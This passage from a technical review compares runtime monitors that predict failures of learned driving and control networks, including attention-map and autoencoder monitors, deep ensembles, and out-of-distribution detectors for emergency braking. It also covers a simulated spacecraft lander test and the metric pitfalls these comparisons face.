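Summing over n = 20 copies of the image, each with different random noise, smooths the result. In normal driving, the map highlights the lane edges. Before a failure, part of the highlighting often moves to the background.

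Stocco and colleagues reduced each map to a single score in several ways, including how much the map changes from frame to frame and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on attention maps instead of camera images. The table shows the share of failures that each monitor predicted, averaged over warnings given one, two and three seconds ahead. Every monitor used the highest score within a one-second window.

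| Cause of failure | Autoencoder on camera images | Change in attention map | Autoencoder on attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 87% | 100% | 89% |
| Milder weather | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Damaged network in sunny weather | 74% | 100% | 100% |

In milder weather, the ordinary autoencoder predicted as many failures as the others. It was weaker with damaged networks, predicting 97 percent of failures one second ahead but only 54 percent three seconds ahead. Cars that had already drifted into an unusual position probably triggered the late warnings. In one run, a damaged network drove straight on at a bend, and the reconstruction error rose above the threshold only once the car was off the road.

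Both autoencoders used a two-number code and the mean squared error, so the difference in the last row comes from what they reconstructed. Unlike a camera image, an attention map depends on the guarded network's weights. Chen and colleagues' detector, which also used saliency maps, had a similar advantage over autoencoders given only the camera image.

How the monitor combined frames mattered even more. The camera autoencoder predicted 74 percent of the damaged networks' failures, but 24 percent when it used the average score in each window, as SelfOracle originally did.

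Both methods raised many false alarms. On average, 44 percent of the alarms based on changes in the attention map were correct, compared with 31 percent for the camera autoencoder. The attention-map monitor is also hard to interpret. An engineer can look at the maps, but the alarm depends on a single number that summarises thousands of pixels.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a more direct measure of the network's uncertainty, the variance among the outputs of a deep ensemble. The ensemble consists of several copies of the steering network, each trained from different random starting weights. The monitor raises an alarm when the variance is too high. Suppose four copies output steering angles of 4, 5, 5 and 6 degrees in one scene and −10, 0, 5 and 25 degrees in another. The average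 is 5 degrees in both scenes, but the variance is 0.5 in the first and 162.5 in the second.

The methods that Grewal and colleagues tested predicted 6 to 15 percent more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, based on more than 250 failures in the same simulator. The ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms, which is the best result of the three simulator studies. However, copies trained on the same data can still produce the same wrong output, and the monitor then raises no alarm. All three studies also tested only lane keeping, so they do not show how well these methods predict collisions with an unknown object on the road.

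### When the detector slows down the brake

An ensemble runs several networks for each image, and an attention map needs 20 noisy copies of it. In a car, such a monitor may share a processor with the network it checks and delay that network's output.

In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) studied this conflict with simulated street scenes and a small computer that could run only one network at a time. An object detector checked for vehicles and pedestrians, and a novelty detector checked for rain heavier than in training. Both had to finish within 250 milliseconds. The car braked if either detector raised an alarm, whereas in SMIRK a novelty alarm cancels the braking.

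They scored each design by its risk:

risk = 3 · P(no braking for an obstacle) + 1 · P(braking without an obstacle)

The weights reflect the view that hitting something head-on is worse than being struck from behind. The car fails to brake for an obstacle only if neither network raises an alarm in time, but every novelty alarm on an empty road causes needless braking.

The best design with a novelty detector had a risk of 0.210, compared with 0.634 for the best object detector alone, and used no more processor time. This is a 67 percent reduction in risk. Yuhas and Easwaran report it as 42.3 percent, but that figure is the difference between the two scores in percentage points.

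The best design gave the object detector images 160 pixels square instead of 192 to make room for the novelty detector. Smaller images make obstacles harder to find, so a team optimising the object detector alone would not have chosen this size.

An autoencoder that rebuilt the whole image did worse in every experiment because it often missed the deadline. The better detector ran only the encoder and checked one number in its output, which the researchers had chosen because it responded to rain. This saved time, but a detector tuned to rain may not react to an unfamiliar object.

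The hardware also limited how often the system could check the road. No design met the requirements at five images per second. Slowing to three allowed more time for each image but did not lower the risk any further, because the networks' own errors had become the main problem.

Needless braking accounted for more than half of the remaining risk, which makes the improvement less impressive. The probability of needless braking was therefore above 0.105. At four images per second, that would mean at least 1,500 needless braking decisions an hour in similar conditions.

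A system can also improve its score by braking too readily. A car that braked at every image would never miss an obstacle, so its risk score would equal the share of images without one. If four in five city images contained a vehicle or pedestrian, that score would be 0.2, slightly lower than the best design's. A fair assessment therefore needs a limit on needless braking as well as a combined score.

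Yuhas and Easwaran also assume that the two networks make independent errors when both finish on time, and that consecutive images are independent. They acknowledge that the second assumption is unrealistic.

### Several detectors on the same data

Early comparisons on road images mostly compared autoencoder designs with one another. Kratz (2019), in *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images*, adapted three designs to high-resolution images and tested them on new weather and landscapes. Two of the three detected these changes reliably in a simulated highway dataset with little variation. Performance was consistently lower on recordings from real roads.

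Newer monitors often compare features from large pretrained models instead of pixels, as Ronecker and colleagues did, but such features alone don't guarantee good failure prediction. Stocco and Calzana rebuilt DeepRoad, an older method that compares features from a pretrained classifier. Their version predicted 33 percent of the failures in their simulator, less than half as many as the autoencoder, and needed much more computation.

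The ranking of detectors also changes with the type of novelty. *Monitizer* (2024) presents a tool for tuning and comparing detectors, and tests them on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The novel inputs included noisy, rotated and colour-inverted digits, as well as a similar collection of Japanese characters. The detectors' performance showed almost no common pattern across these types of novelty, so a developer cannot choose one from a single ranking.

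Mittag and colleagues compared an autoencoder with seven other detectors in July 2026. They tested them on a simulated spacecraft that a learned program lands with four engine commands. The detectors received eight numbers at each step, including position, speed and tilt. The researchers introduced nine faults, such as noisy sensors, delayed readings and a stuck engine control, and recorded 20 flights with each fault.

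The autoencoder ranked fifth of the eight detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.705, and was not the best for any fault. A set of networks that predict the next state from the current state and the engine command ranked first, at 0.874. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings ranked second, at 0.839.

These figures depend on choosing the comparison carefully. One detector's score rose during every flight, even without a fault. Because the faults always began a third of the way through, the detector appeared excellent, with an AUROC of 0.901. When Mittag and colleagues compared faulty and normal flights at the same time steps, the AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance.

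The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the highest score on a held-out set of normal data. The autoencoder took 130 steps and the detector based on simple statistics took 49. None of the eight detectors did well when the fault affected only one engine command, and the best AUROC in that case was 0.636.

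### Whether a readable monitor detects less

The statistics-based detector in the spacecraft test is fairly close to a readable monitor. It uses quantities such as the average, slope and variation of named readings, so an engineer could see, for example, that the tilt had varied more than usual. It had a higher AUROC, fewer false alarms and a shorter delay than the autoencoder. However, it combines many statistics into one score, and it received the named readings directly from the simulator, whereas a car's camera supplies pixels.

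Guérin and colleagues tested the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues against five other monitors on photographs. It caught the largest share of the classifier's errors but did not stand out at detecting novelty.

On average, a simple version with one box per class caught 75 percent of the errors, and 68 percent of its alarms were correct. The share of errors caught rose to 77 percent when Guérin and colleagues built the boxes only from images the classifier had labelled correctly. These results are compatible with the low precision Lukina and colleagues found on some datasets, since a monitor that rejects more inputs tends to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

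These results do not support a general rule that readability reduces detection. They also do not show that readable monitors are better on the road, because the photograph tests included no autoencoder and the spacecraft had no camera.

The next table collects the main figures. A blank means that the study did not report the value in a comparable form.

| Study and method | Data | Detected | False alarms | Timing of alarm |
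|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and Calzana, autoencoder on camera images | Simulated driving in unfamiliar weather | 77% of failures | 12% of safe windows | more than 4 s before failure |
| Stocco and Calzana, DeepRoad | Same | 33% of failures | 10% of safe windows | more than 4 s before failure |
| Stocco and colleagues, autoencoder on camera images | Simulated driving, unfamiliar weather and damaged networks | 86% of failures | | 1 to 3 s before failure |
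| Stocco and colleagues, change in attention map | Same | 99% of failures | | 1 to 3 s before failure |
| Guérin and colleagues, boxes | Photographs, 54 tests | 75% of errors | | |
| Mittag and colleagues, autoencoder | Simulated spacecraft, nine faults | 95% of faulty steps | 67% of normal steps | 130 steps after fault |
| Mittag and colleagues, statistics of recent readings | Same | 95% of faulty steps | 38% of normal steps | 49 steps after fault |
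| Mittag and colleagues, prediction of next state | Same | 95% of faulty steps | 38% of normal steps | 272 steps after fault |

Only rows from the same study are comparable, because the studies count different events. In the spacecraft rows, the researchers fixed the detection rate at 95 percent to compare false alarms, but measured the delays at each detector's own threshold.

### The comparisons that are missing

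None of these studies compares a readable monitor with an autoencoder in a complete vehicle or robot that reacts to the alarms. The closest is the 2026 test in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, where a novelty alarm stopped a real car, but it included no other novelty monitor for comparison and reported no error rates. The robot-arm experiment included both a language model and an autoencoder, but they received different inputs.

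A decisive test would run the same car on the same routes with one monitor at a time: an autoencoder, bounds on hidden-unit activations, direct checks of speed and weather, an ensemble, or a vision-language model. All would use the same computer and fallback, and their thresholds would be set to produce the same number of needless stops per hour. Some runs would include unknown objects, and others would use a damaged network in familiar conditions. The test would count the crashes each monitor prevented, which none of the simulator studies measured.

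If crashes occurred in 5 percent of runs with one monitor and 3 percent with another, such a test would need about 1,500 runs with each monitor to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That many runs is impractical in a parking lot but feasible in a simulator.
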